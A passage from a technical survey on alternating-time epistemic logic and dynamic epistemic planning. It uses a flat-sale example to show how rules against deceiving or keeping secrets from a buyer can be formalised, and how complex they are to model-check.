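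⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ requires φ to be true at every state of every such path, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ requires it to be true at some state of every such path. Knowledge works as before, except that ∼_a now links states, so K_a φ is true at q when φ is true at every state that ∼_a links to q. An observer in ATEL therefore remembers only what the current state records, and a designer who wants perfect recall has to write everything the observer has seen into the state. ATEL has no belief operator, but a designer can add B_h by ranking the linked states by plausibility, as Friedman and Halpern do, without changing the clause for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

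One of van der Hoek and Wooldridge's examples is

K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ,

whatever a knows, a can bring b to know. This fails in the flat sale. The seller in w1 knows that the flat is damp, but words alone can change only what this buyer believes, not what the buyer knows. If the seller can also hold a reliable damp meter to the wall, the formula becomes true for d. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge also write down the goal of a private message, ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X (K_a φ ∧ K_b φ ∧ ¬K_c φ): a and b can arrange that both know φ at the next step while c does not.

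### Restricting abilities and restricting behaviour

Let m stand for d ∧ B_h ¬d, the buyer's mistake about the damp. The false-belief rule from the first section is G ¬m, which restricts what happens. The corresponding rule about ability is

¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m,

the seller has no strategy that guarantees the mistake.

If the flat is damp and the buyer has no prior leaning, saying "no damp" leads to a state where m is true, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m is true and the ability rule fails. The rule fails before the seller says anything, and honestly saying "damp" afterwards does not repair the failure. To repair it, the designer would have to change the game, for example by removing the message "no damp" or teaching buyers to disregard what sellers say about damp.

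Now add a surveyor (u), whom the buyer trusts over the seller. At the same moment as the seller speaks, the surveyor stays away, reports "damp" or reports "dry". The seller can no longer guarantee the mistake, because a correct report would prevent it. The two rules then come apart in both directions:

| Game | What happens in a damp flat | Ability rule ¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m | Behaviour rule G ¬m |
|---|---|---|---|
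| No surveyor | seller says "damp" | fails | holds |
| No surveyor | seller says "no damp" | fails | fails |
| Surveyor possible | seller says "damp", surveyor stays away | holds | holds |
| Surveyor possible | seller says "no damp", surveyor stays away | holds | fails |

In the last row the seller lies and no surveyor exposes the lie. The ability rule still holds, but only because a surveyor could have exposed it, which is the same loophole that let liars escape active responsibility. The rule holds however unlikely a survey is. Even if surveyors visit only one flat in a thousand, so that lying almost always works, the seller has no strategy that guarantees the mistake.

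A designer can tighten the rule by enlarging the group. The formula ¬⟨⟨s,u⟩⟩F m means that even a seller who has bribed the surveyor cannot guarantee the mistake. It is false here, because the seller can lie while the surveyor stays away. With every agent in the group, the strategies determine the whole path, so ¬⟨⟨s,h,u⟩⟩F m means that no path the game permits contains the mistake. This is the behaviour rule applied to everything the seller could do, rather than to what the seller's policy actually does.

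Ability rules are therefore mainly rules for whoever builds the agent's surroundings. They are also poorly suited to training, because a reward depends on what happened, not on what the agent could have made happen. The ability operator is still useful before training. If ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬m is true, the seller has some strategy that keeps the behaviour rule whatever anyone else does. The formula is true when the flat is damp and there is no surveyor, because the seller can keep the rule by being honest or staying silent. It is false once a surveyor might wrongly report "dry", so a designer who imposes G ¬m in that game demands something no policy can guarantee.

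### Strategies that nobody could follow

The original semantics of ATEL is flawed because its strategies assign actions to histories of states, including parts of the state that the agent cannot see. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this with a robber in front of a safe. A banker has set the code to 0 or 1, and a wrong guess locks the robber in the vault. "Type 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" counts as a strategy, so in ATEL the robber is able to open the safe even though he does not know the code.

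The same thing can happen in the flat sale. The flat is damp, and in the start state q0 an agency sends one of two buyers. The buyer in q1 is trusting, while the buyer in q2 thinks the seller is a habitual liar and believes the opposite of whatever the seller says. The seller cannot tell which buyer has come and must say either "damp" or "no damp".

| State | Seller says "damp" | Seller says "no damp" |
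|---|---|---|
| q1, trusting buyer | no mistake | mistake |
| q2, suspicious buyer | mistake | no mistake |

The original clause makes ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m true at q0. The strategy that proves it is to say "no damp" to the trusting buyer and "damp" to the suspicious one, but the seller cannot carry out this strategy.

Adding a knowledge operator does not help. In both q1 and q2 some message produces the mistake, so K_s ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X m is true in both. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) point out in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* that such a formula shows only that each state the agent considers possible has a strategy, which may differ from state to state.

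Van der Hoek and Wooldridge recognized part of the difficulty. They stated the condition that an agent should act the same way in states it cannot tell apart, and remarked that no ATEL formula seemed to express it. They also proposed a formula for the weaker condition that the same actions are available in such states, but Ågotnes later showed that the formula does not correspond to that condition.

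The original semantics overstates what agents can do, which affects rules differently depending on whether they deny or require an ability. A prohibition such as ¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m becomes too strict, because it rules out some games in which the seller could bring about m only by guessing. A requirement such as ⟨⟨s⟩⟩G ¬m becomes too weak, because it may hold even when the seller could not find out how to comply.

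### Knowing that a strategy works and knowing which

The usual fix is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. The formula ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m is then false at q0, as it should be, because the seller must use the same message for both buyers and each message fails with one of them.

Once a buyer has arrived, uniformity alone is too weak. Suppose the trusting buyer is at the door, so that the actual state is q1. "Say 'no damp' to everyone" is a uniform strategy, and from q1 it produces the mistake, so ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X m is true at q1. "Say 'damp' to everyone" makes the formula true at q2. The seller therefore still knows that some uniform strategy works. What the seller lacks is knowledge of which one, and the difference lies in the order of two quantifiers:

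- Knowing that some strategy works: for every state the seller considers possible, there is a strategy that succeeds from it.
- Knowing which strategy works: there is a strategy that succeeds from every state the seller considers possible.

Philosophers call the weaker kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the stronger kind *de re*. Jamroga and van der Hoek introduced a family of operators for the stronger kind, which express that group G has a uniform strategy that group H knows will succeed. G and H can differ. In an example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, a company's consultants work out a plan that its staff then carry out. Similarly, a seller might read out a script that somebody else has tested on buyers.

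Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to get the same effect by combining simple operators. In their logic, a formula is true or false at a *set* of states. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true at a set Q when A has a single strategy that succeeds from every state in Q. They then add an operator for constructive knowledge, written 𝕂 here:

𝕂_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true at q if and only if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true at the set of all states that a cannot distinguish from q.

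The term "constructive knowledge" comes from constructive mathematics, in which proving that an object exists requires producing it. At q1 the set is {q1, q2}, and no single message misleads the buyer in both states, so 𝕂_s ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X m is false, although K_s ⟨⟨s⟩⟩X m is true. If the seller learns that the buyer is trusting, the set shrinks to {q1} and the constructive formula becomes true. Telling the seller more about the buyer can break a rule that the seller must not be able to mislead the buyer, even if nothing else in the game changes.

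Jamroga and Ågotnes use a gang of robbers to illustrate what a group must know to choose a plan. If the robbers can talk beforehand, they may pool what they know to find one. If they have to coordinate on the spot, each must identify the same plan, know that the others have identified it, know that the others know this, and so on. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore include separate constructive operators for pooled, mutual and common knowledge in their logic.

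The constructive version comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "able to deceive", but ¬𝕂_s ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m is a weak protection on its own. If 95% of buyers are trusting, a seller who says "no damp" to everyone misleads 95% of them, yet the rule still holds because the lie is not certain to work. Halpern and O'Neill object to defining secrecy as the absence of certain knowledge, and their objection applies just as well to defining safety as the absence of certain success.

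### How hard it is to check

Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. For ability formulas the difficulty depends on what strategies may use. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, follow a classification by Schobbens, which separates whether agents see the whole state from whether they remember the past:

| | Strategy uses the current state or observation only | Strategy uses the whole history |
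|---|---|---|
| Agents see the whole state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Agents see part of the state | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | undecidable |

When agents can see the whole state, the same ATL formulas are true whether or not agents have memory, and checking a formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the formula's length. To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is true. It then repeatedly deletes every state from which A cannot force the next state to be in the set, until there are none left to delete. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge showed that the problem remains polynomial when knowledge operators are added. Their *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* therefore treats planning to bring about someone's knowledge as ATEL model checking, although under the original semantics the plan might be one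 that nobody could follow.

Jamroga and Ågotnes warn against too much optimism even here, because the result is stated in terms of the number of transitions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, so a game with a short description can have a very large transition table.

When agents see only part of the state and act only on their current observation, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to NP questions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A single ability question is in NP because a uniform strategy without memory is a table with one action per observation, which is short enough to guess and easy to check. Nested ability operators require several such questions in turn. The deletion algorithm is no longer correct, since it decides state by state and may choose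 different actions in states the agent cannot tell apart.

The problem is also hard in practice. In *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2015) report results for a game in which workers attack and defend three castles. The task was to determine whether the workers of two castles could defeat the third. With three workers and an agent for the environment, the model checker MCMAS took 72 seconds, and another checker, SMC, had not finished after two hours. With four workers, neither finished in two hours.

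### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman had announced that the problem is undecidable when agents see only part of the state and remember everything, citing an unpublished result by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved this in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a three-agent game in which ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so no algorithm can decide whether the formula is true in an arbitrary game of this kind.

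The game has finitely many states, so no state can hold the whole tape. Dima and Ţiplea instead spread the tape across the game's possible paths. Agent 3's early choices determine which position a path represents, either a cell of the tape or a separator between two neighbouring cells. All the possible paths at a given moment, laid side by side, represent the whole tape. Agents 1 and 2 must keep every path out of an error state.

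They can do this only by simulating the machine correctly, because of what each of them cannot see. Agent 1 cannot tell the path for a cell from the path for the separator on its right. Agent 2 cannot tell that separator from the next cell. Suppose the machine is reading cell 4 and its program says to write a new symbol and move right:

1. On the path for cell 4, agent 1 must play the action that names this move, or the path goes to the error state. The cell then takes its new symbol.
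2. Agent 1 must play the same action on the path for the separator to the right, which looks identical to agent 1. The separator's state now records the move.
3. On the separator's path, agent 2 must respond at the next moment with an action that names the same move.
4. Agent 2 must play that action on the path for cell 5 too, which looks identical to agent 2. The state for cell 5 now records that the machine is reading it.

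The agents swap roles for a move to the left. If the machine halts, agent 1 has no correct action on the path for the current cell, and that path reaches the error state. If the machine never halts, both agents can work out its moves in advance and keep every path safe forever.

### What restores decidability

The construction needs a group of at least two agents who see different things. Dima, Enea and Guelev prove that the problem is decidable with perfect recall when the members of a group act on their pooled observations, as if an adviser collected what each of them sees and told each of them what to do. Their ability operator already requires the group to know which strategy works, and their language includes knowledge operators, also with perfect recall. A single agent pools its observations trivially, so a rule such as

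¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F (K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r),

the seller cannot ensure that the buyer finds out about the reserve price, is decidable even if the seller and the buyer both remember everything.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, show that model checking is decidable if the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees at least as much as the next. It remains decidable if the order changes during play or lapses for a while. Their logic has no knowledge operators, so a designer would have to write the buyer's knowledge into the states as an ordinary fact. Model checking is also decidable when all actions are public, so that the agents differ only in what they knew at the start.

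A person talking to an AI assistant fits neither condition well. Both see the messages, but the person may not see the assistant's searches or calls to other software, and the assistant does not see what the person does away from the keyboard, so there is no hierarchy between them. This matters only for formulas that put both in the same group, such as "the person and the assistant can together ensure that the person learns the diagnosis". A rule about what the assistant can do to the person has only the assistant in the group, so the person's private information causes no undecidability. The problem returns when the group contains two assistants with access to different files, or the seller and a bribed surveyor.

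A designer can also avoid the hard cases by accepting false alarms. Every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the original, overly permissive sense. So if the polynomial-time check shows that a seller who sees everything could not guarantee the mistake, then no seller who sees less could guarantee it either, with or without memory. This works for a plain prohibition such as ¬⟨⟨s⟩⟩F m, where m contains no further ability operators. The game with the trusting and the suspicious buyer produces a false alarm, because a seller who sees everything could guarantee the mistake but the actual seller could not.

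### Epistemic strategy logic

ATEL can express that the seller has some strategy, but it cannot refer to the strategy the seller is actually using. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make each agent's strategy part of the state and write σ(i) for the strategy of agent i. Their operator D_G φ means that φ follows from the information in G, which can contain strategies as well as observations. D_{s,σ(s)} φ means that the seller can deduce φ from what the seller sees and the seller's own strategy. D_{h,σ(s)} φ means that the buyer could deduce φ from what the buyer sees if the buyer also knew the seller's strategy.

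The ability operator then splits into two steps. With e for the full state of the environment, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ becomes

¬D_{e} ¬D_{e,σ(A)} φ.

The outer part, ¬D_{e} ¬, keeps the state fixed and picks new strategies for everybody. The inner part keeps both the state and A's new strategy fixed and requires φ to hold whatever strategies the others use. Replacing e in the inner part with what A can see gives the version in which A knows which strategy works.

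This notation can express the but-for test from the previous section, which ATEL cannot. The test holds the surveyor's conduct fixed and varies the seller's, whereas ⟨⟨s⟩⟩ lets the surveyor do anything. Evaluated just before the seller speaks, the formula is

¬D_{e,σ(u)} ¬D_{e,σ(s),σ(u)} X ¬m,

given what the surveyor is actually going to do, the seller has some strategy that avoids the mistake. When the seller lies and the surveyor stays away, the formula is true, because the seller could have said "damp". When the surveyor wrongly reports that the flat is dry, every message leaves the buyer mistaken and the formula is false. Both verdicts match the but-for test.

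The previous section's preferred rule also requires the seller to have known that the buyer would end up mistaken. The natural way to add this condition is D_{s,σ(s)} X m, but that formula requires the seller to be certain, so it excuses a liar who cannot rule out a survey, as Bonnet and colleagues' definition of deception does. A designer would need a belief operator for the seller that requires only that the seller find a survey less plausible than no survey.

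Model checking the full logic is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it can require memory exponential in the size of the input. The formulas above belong to a fragment for which model checking needs only polynomial memory. Both results assume that agents act and reason only on their current observation. Perfect recall would again make the problem undecidable.

Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, developed a separate logic under the same name, with explicit quantifiers over strategies. In one example, A secretly picks 0 or 1, and B then wins if it picks the other number. After A's choice, K_B ∃y X win_B is true, where y ranges over B's strategies, because B knows that a winning move exists. But ∃y K_B X win_B is false, because there is no particular move that B knows will win. The order of K_B and ∃y distinguishes these two kinds of knowledge, so the logic needs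 no special operator for them. Checking a formula against a model takes time that is polynomial in the size of the model but grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the formula. Belardinelli calls the logic naive because its strategies, like those of the original ATEL, can assign different actions to states that an agent cannot tell apart.

In all these logics the relation ∼_h is part of the input. None of them derives it from the messages, so the designer has to specify, for every state a conversation could reach, which other states the observer cannot distinguish from it.

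## Epistemic planning: how actions change what others believe

In dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a designer describes each action once, including who notices what, and a general rule determines what everyone knows or believes afterwards. The designer therefore does not have to list which states an observer cannot tell apart after every possible conversation. Epistemic planning uses the rule to search for a sequence of actions that leads from one state of knowledge to another, much as ordinary automated planning searches for the steps that get a parcel home from the post office.

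### The parts of a planning task

Bolander defines an epistemic planning task by three things:

- an initial epistemic model, with its worlds, the facts true in each, a relation for each person, and a mark on the actual world;
- a finite set of actions, each described by an action model;
- a goal formula, such as K_h d, "the buyer knows that the flat is damp".

An action model is like an epistemic model, but with events in place of worlds. An event is something that might be happening when the action takes place. Its precondition is a formula that must be true for the event to occur, and its postcondition lists the facts that the event changes. Each person has a relation on the events that records which ones that person can tell apart. A solution is a finite sequence of actions in which each action can be carried out when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

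If the planner does not know which world is actual, Bolander marks every world the planner considers possible, and the goal must come true in all of them. This matches the constructive reading of ability in the previous section, where a single plan must work regardless of the facts the planner cannot see.

### One private message, step by step

Suppose a rival buyer, c, joins the flat sale. The seller emails c an unforgeable surveyor's certificate that the flat is damp. The first buyer, h, is not copied in and suspects nothing. The reserve price is irrelevant here, so two worlds are enough: v1, where the flat is damp, and v2, where it is dry. The actual world is v1. Before the email, only the seller knows this.

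The action model has two events. The event *send* has the precondition d, because the certificate exists only if the flat is damp. The event *none*, in which nothing happens, has a precondition that is always true. Neither event changes any facts. The seller and c can tell the two events apart, but when *send* occurs, h is convinced that nothing has happened. A two-way link can only express that h is unsure which event is taking place, so h's relation becomes a set of arrows pointing to what h considers possible, one from *send* to *none* and one from *none* to itself. Since h's arrow from *send* leads away from the actual event, the right operator for h is now B_h, not K_h.

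The product update then builds the new model:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. *Send* can occur only in v1 and *none* can occur in both worlds, which gives three pairs.
2. Draw an arrow for a person from (w, e) to (w′, e′) if that person has an arrow from w to w′ and also one from e to e′.
3. Give each pair the facts of its old world, changed as the event's postcondition requires.
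4. Mark the pair that consists of the actual world and the actual event.

Square brackets mark the actual world. The drawing leaves out the seller's arrows and every arrow from a world to itself. Everyone has an arrow from each world to itself, except that h has none at the top world after the message.

```
BEFORE

    [v1: damp]  <------ h, c ------>  v2: dry

AFTER

                [(v1, send): damp]
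                  /            \
               h /              \ h
                v                v
  (v1, none): damp  <-- h, c -->  (v2, none): dry
```

At the top world, c considers only that world possible and therefore knows that the flat is damp. From there, h's arrows lead to the two lower worlds, which match the situation before the message. So h still has no opinion about the damp, and the rule against d ∧ B_h ¬d holds. But c is ignorant in both lower worlds, so h falsely believes that c does not know about the damp. The private message has left h, who never received it, with a false belief, and h may bid against c thinking that both are guessing.

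The designer can change this outcome by editing h's arrows from a single event:

| When the seller sends the certificate, h considers possible | What h then believes about the damp | What h then believes about c |
|---|---|---|
| only *none* | no opinion | wrongly, that c does not know |
| both events | no opinion | no opinion on whether c knows |
| only *send* | that the flat is damp | that c knows |

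This is less work than specifying the relation for every state of a conversation, though Bolander warns that designing action models for several observers is difficult.

### When a true statement destroys a belief

The product update works badly when an observer is already mistaken. Suppose the seller has told h "no damp" and h believes it, so that h's arrows from both worlds lead only to v2. The seller now shows h the certificate. This action has one event, with precondition d, so the update removes v2. Only the damp world, v1, remains, and h has no arrow from it because h's only arrow from v1 led to v2.

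B_h φ is true when φ is true at every world that h's arrows lead to. With no arrows left, B_h φ is true for every φ, so h believes both that the flat is damp and that it is dry. The formula d ∧ B_h ¬d is also true, so the rule treats a buyer holding proof of the damp as deceived. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that the update can turn a model in which everyone's beliefs are consistent into one in which they are not.

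A lemma in Achilleos (2026), *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, shows that if no action changes any facts, a belief about plain facts, once held, survives every later update. The seller therefore cannot remove B_h ¬d. A planner using this model would gain nothing by admitting a lie, since the buyer would count as deceived either way.

### Ranking worlds instead of deleting them

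The remedy is to return to Friedman and Halpern's ranking of the worlds the observer cannot rule out, and to add a ranking of events. The logicians Baltag and Smets proposed a rule for combining the two: (w, e) ranks above (w′, e′) if the observer finds e more plausible than e′. If the two events are equally plausible, the pairs are ranked in the same order as w and w′.

In the flat sale, we now model the message "no damp" as two events that the buyer h cannot tell apart. *Honest* has the precondition ¬d and *lie* has the precondition d. A trusting buyer ranks *honest* higher. After the message, two linked worlds remain, (v1, *lie*) and (v2, *honest*), and the second ranks higher, so B_h ¬d is true. This time the actual world is still among those h cannot rule out. When the seller produces the certificate, the update deletes (v2, *honest*) and leaves (v1, *lie*). The buyer now knows that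 the flat is damp and that the seller lied, because the only remaining world has the lie in its history.

A buyer who finds the two events equally plausible keeps whatever leaning they had before the message. The designer therefore uses the ranking of events to specify how far the observer trusts the agent. Burigana and colleagues mention another approach, which avoids revision by restricting the initial models and actions so that beliefs cannot become inconsistent. This helps only where true statements never contradict what anyone believes, so it is a poor fit for a rule about deception.

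### Prohibitions along the whole plan

A goal formula describes only the end of a plan. In Bolander's birthday example, the goal requires only that the father's daughter does not know about the present at the end. People in the same room see him wrap it, so if she is at home he has to wrap it at the post office.

For false belief, a test at the end is not enough. Consider the plan "say 'no damp', take the deposit, show the certificate". In the final state the buyer knows about the damp, so a planner with the goal ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) would accept the plan. To impose the rule G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d), the planner has to test every state along the way. If s₀ is the initial model, a₁, …, aₙ are the actions, ⊗ is the product update and χ is the forbidden condition, the requirement is

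s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ a_k ⊨ ¬χ for every k from 0 to n.

A planner that searches forward can enforce this by abandoning any branch that reaches a state where χ is true.

Secrecy about a fixed fact is easier to check. By Achilleos's lemma, a buyer who learns that the reserve price is low never stops knowing it, so testing only the last state also catches earlier leaks. That test can miss leaks if the fact can change. The seller could reveal that the reserve is low and then privately reconsider it, so that by the end the buyer no longer knows whether it is low.

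The prohibition on χ has to stay in the planner, outside the model of what the buyer knows. If ¬χ were a precondition of every action, a buyer who saw any action take place could rule out every world in which χ was true. Suppose χ means that the flat is damp and the buyer thinks it is dry, so the seller cannot act while that is true. A buyer who assumes the flat is dry and then hears the seller remark on the weather can conclude that the flat really is dry.

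### How hard it is to find a plan

The plan existence problem is to decide whether a given task has a solution. Its complexity depends on the size of the action descriptions, whereas the complexity in the results for ATEL depends on the size of the state space.

Two features of the actions matter most. One is whether they can change facts. The other is the modal depth of their preconditions, meaning how deeply knowledge operators nest: d has depth 0, K_h d has depth 1 and K_s K_h d has depth 2. For two or more people, the results are:

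| Preconditions | Facts stay fixed | Facts can change |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: plain facts only | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Depth 1 | undecidable | undecidable |
| Depth 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable |

In the decidable case with changing facts, the known upper bound for a goal of depth n is a tower of n + 1 exponentials. The problem becomes NP-complete when preconditions involve only plain facts, facts stay fixed, and the actions are of certain simple kinds, such as public and private announcements. Burigana and colleagues describe these kinds by the shape of the action model, which is a single event or a chain of events. If the events can form a tree, the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

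The case of depth 1 with fixed facts stayed open for years, until Achilleos settled it in April 2026. It covers some ordinary conversations, such as the private phone call Bolander models, in which one person asks another whether φ is true and gets a sincere answer. The event "yes" has the precondition that the speaker knows φ, while everyone else believes that nothing is happening. Sincerity and privacy together are enough to put a task outside the decidable row, although a particular task there may still be easy to solve.

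The difficulty of planning also depends on how many agents' knowledge the model includes. For a single agent who always knows what they do not know, the problem is only NP-complete when preconditions have depth at most 1 and actions cannot change facts. A designer who cares only about what one buyer knows about the damp and the reserve price can often leave everyone else's knowledge out of the model. Planning becomes harder when the model also includes what the buyer thinks the seller knows.

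### How a plan can solve an unsolvable puzzle

Achilleos's proof uses a puzzle devised by Emil Post. The player gets a set of tiles, each with a string of bits on the top and another on the bottom, and must lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. The player may use each tile more than once. For example, if tile 1 has 1 on top and 10 below, and tile 2 has 01 on top and 1 below, then laying tile 1 followed by tile 2 gives 101 on both lines. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether the puzzle has a solution.

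Achilleos turns any set of tiles into a planning task that has a solution exactly when the puzzle does:

1. The initial model has a root world with two branches, one for the top line and one for the bottom. Each ends in a loop of worlds labelled 0 and 1, which serves as a supply of bits.
2. There is one action for each tile. Its events copy worlds out of the loops and append the tile's two strings to the two branches. This works because the product update makes several copies of a world when several events can occur there.
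3. A switching action deletes the loops, after which no more tiles can follow.
4. Two further actions remove a final 0 or a final 1 from both branches. If either branch does not end in that bit, the action leaves a mark of failure that no later action can erase.
5. The goal is that the plan has laid at least one tile, both branches are empty and there is no mark of failure.

For the two tiles above, the plan is to add tile 1, add tile 2, switch, and then remove the bits 1, 0 and 1. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because each event needs to check only the next world along a branch, for instance to see whether another bit follows. In the version for two people, the links along a branch alternate between them, so a bit stored deep in the branch is part of what the first person thinks the second thinks the first thinks, and so on. The construction uses nested beliefs as unlimited storage,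 and the ways of restoring decidability all limit that storage.

One way is to cap the plan's length. Another is to require that no two events of an action can occur in the same world, which stops the update from copying worlds. The second restriction would exclude the private email to c, since *none* can occur wherever *send* can.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning (Preprint)*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) limit how deeply the planner reasons about other minds. After each update, their algorithm replaces the model with the smallest one that agrees with it on all formulas up to a depth b. For example, if the same facts are true in every world of a chain of b steps, a planner that reasons only to depth b cannot distinguish the chain from a single world with an arrow back to itself, so the algorithm stores the single world.

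Compression can reduce accuracy later. If a compressed model is correct only up to depth 3 and the next action has a precondition of depth 1, the result is guaranteed correct only up to depth 2. The algorithm tracks the remaining depth and abandons a branch when too little is left to evaluate the goal. If it finds no plan, it raises b and starts again.

Every plan it returns is a solution, but for a given b it is guaranteed to find a plan only if one exists within that depth. The version that keeps raising b will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. With b fixed, the problem is complete for the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of b + 1 exponentials.

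This makes the method more useful for finding a permitted plan than for proving that no harmful plan exists. If the planner finds no way to deceive the buyer at depth 2, a plan that needs depth 3 may still exist. A designer who adds a prohibition must also leave enough depth to evaluate it at every step. Actions whose preconditions mention only plain facts use up no depth, so they require no extra depth.

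### Requiring knowledge to commute

Burigana and colleagues leave the actions alone and restrict the models. They add an axiom to the logic of knowledge:

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ,

if i knows that j knows φ, then j knows that i knows φ. In models that satisfy this commutativity axiom, any two connected worlds are at most n steps apart, where n is the number of people. Once duplicate worlds are merged, the number of people and of basic facts limits the size of every model. The search space is then finite and plan existence is decidable.

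The product update does not preserve the axiom, so the planner rejects any plan that passes through a state where the axiom fails. For example, two generals who want to attack together communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When the first message arrives, general B knows that general A knows about the attack. But A cannot be sure that the message arrived, so A does not know that B knows. The axiom therefore fails, and the search stops. If the goal is common knowledge of the attack, the planner correctly reports that no plan exists, whereas an ordinary search would keep adding messages to the plan forever. But if the goal is only for B to learn of the attack, the planner still rejects the plan of delivering a single message, even though it would work.

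The axiom suits teams whose members act in full view of one another, but it suits secrecy much less. Suppose the seller secretly reads an email in which the bank approves the buyer's mortgage. The seller knows that the buyer knows about the approval, so the axiom would require the buyer to know that the seller knows about it too. The axiom therefore rules out covert surveillance. The result also concerns only knowledge, so it excludes observers who, like h in the private email, wrongly believe that nothing has happened.

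One weaker version of the axiom requires only that long alternations such as K_i K_j K_i K_j φ can be reordered as K_j K_i K_j K_i φ. It keeps the problem decidable for two people but not for three or more.

### Compiling beliefs into ordinary facts

Classical planners are fast, mature programs, but they have no built-in way to represent beliefs. Bolander notes that researchers have translated a restricted fragment of epistemic planning into the language these planners use. A simple way to do this is to treat each belief, such as B_h d or B_h B_s ¬d, as a separate fact that actions can make true or false. A classical planner needs a finite list of facts, so the designer has to fix a maximum depth of nesting in advance. With two basic facts, their negations and two people, the list has 12 items at a maximum depth of 1 and 60 at a maximum depth of 3.

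The encoding cannot represent beliefs nested more deeply than the limit. It also cannot represent a buyer's belief that "the flat is damp or the reserve is low" when the buyer believes neither half. But a nesting depth of 1 may be enough for a rule against d ∧ B_h ¬d, and the prohibition is then an ordinary constraint on facts.

### Planning against opponents

A plan assumes that nobody else acts. In a DEL game, other parties also act, and the question is whether one side has a strategy that succeeds whatever they do. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) studies two versions, both with the aim of reaching a state where some epistemic formula is true. In the first, a controller plays against an environment, both see everything, and the people in the model only watch. In the second, the players are people in the model and must act on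 what they know.

In their later work, Maubert and colleagues allow any LTLK formula as the aim, so a player can be tasked with ensuring G ¬(K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r), which means that h never knows whether r is true. In the table, a public action is one that everyone observes, and a public announcement is a public action that changes no facts. A propositional action may be private, but its preconditions and postconditions mention only plain facts.

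| | Public announcements | Public actions | Propositional actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without opponents | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| All-seeing controller | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Team with limited views, goal to reach | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable, but decidable for a hierarchy | undecidable |
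| Team with limited views, LTLK goal | PSPACE-complete in a fragment | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable, but decidable for a hierarchy | undecidable |

The hierarchy is the same kind as in the previous section. A seller who acts alone forms a hierarchy of one, so the cases in the propositional column are decidable for that seller, even with private messages and an LTLK prohibition.

Public actions are manageable because they never add worlds. Each one can only delete worlds or change facts in those that remain, so the game has finitely many distinct positions. With m worlds and p basic facts, there are at most m(2^p + 1)^m. The flat sale, with four worlds and two facts, has at most 2,500, not counting whose turn it is. Announcements allow a stronger argument because each informative one deletes at least one world. A game that starts with four worlds therefore contains at most three informative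 announcements, and the algorithm can shorten the runs of uninformative ones between them.

The PSPACE result for LTLK goals applies only if the players take turns in a fixed order, there is one initial world, and the formula contains no "next" operator (X) and no temporal operator inside a knowledge operator. The secrecy rule qualifies, but a rule that starts with X so that it applies only after the seller has spoken does not.

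The models in both papers handle false belief less well. For teams with limited views, both papers assume that if a person cannot tell one world from another, the reverse also holds, so nobody is ever wrong. A lie can appear only as a statement without a precondition, which changes nobody's knowledge. The version with an all-seeing controller does allow false beliefs, because its arrows between worlds can lead away from the actual one. The controller's aim there is to reach a state rather than avoid one, but a designer can swap the roles of controller and environment. Both sides see everything, so one of them must have a winning strategy, and if the environment cannot force the buyer into a false belief, the controller can prevent it forever.

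All these games also assume that the observer does not know the agent's strategy. Maubert and colleagues let K_h range over every play that the rules allow, including plays the strategy would never produce, and they note that DEL planning does the same. The seller in the first section gives away a low reserve price by staying silent. If the rules allow every message in every world, that seller therefore passes the secrecy test, even when the buyer has noticed the pattern in other sales.

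## Why a belief constraint cannot be checked on a single run

Whether a seller's silence gives away a low reserve price, and so breaks the secrecy rule, depends on which other conversations the buyer thinks could have happened. Rules about what others know or believe all depend on such alternatives, so a complete transcript, even with the hidden facts filled in, is not enough to decide whether an agent kept one.

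### One transcript, two verdicts

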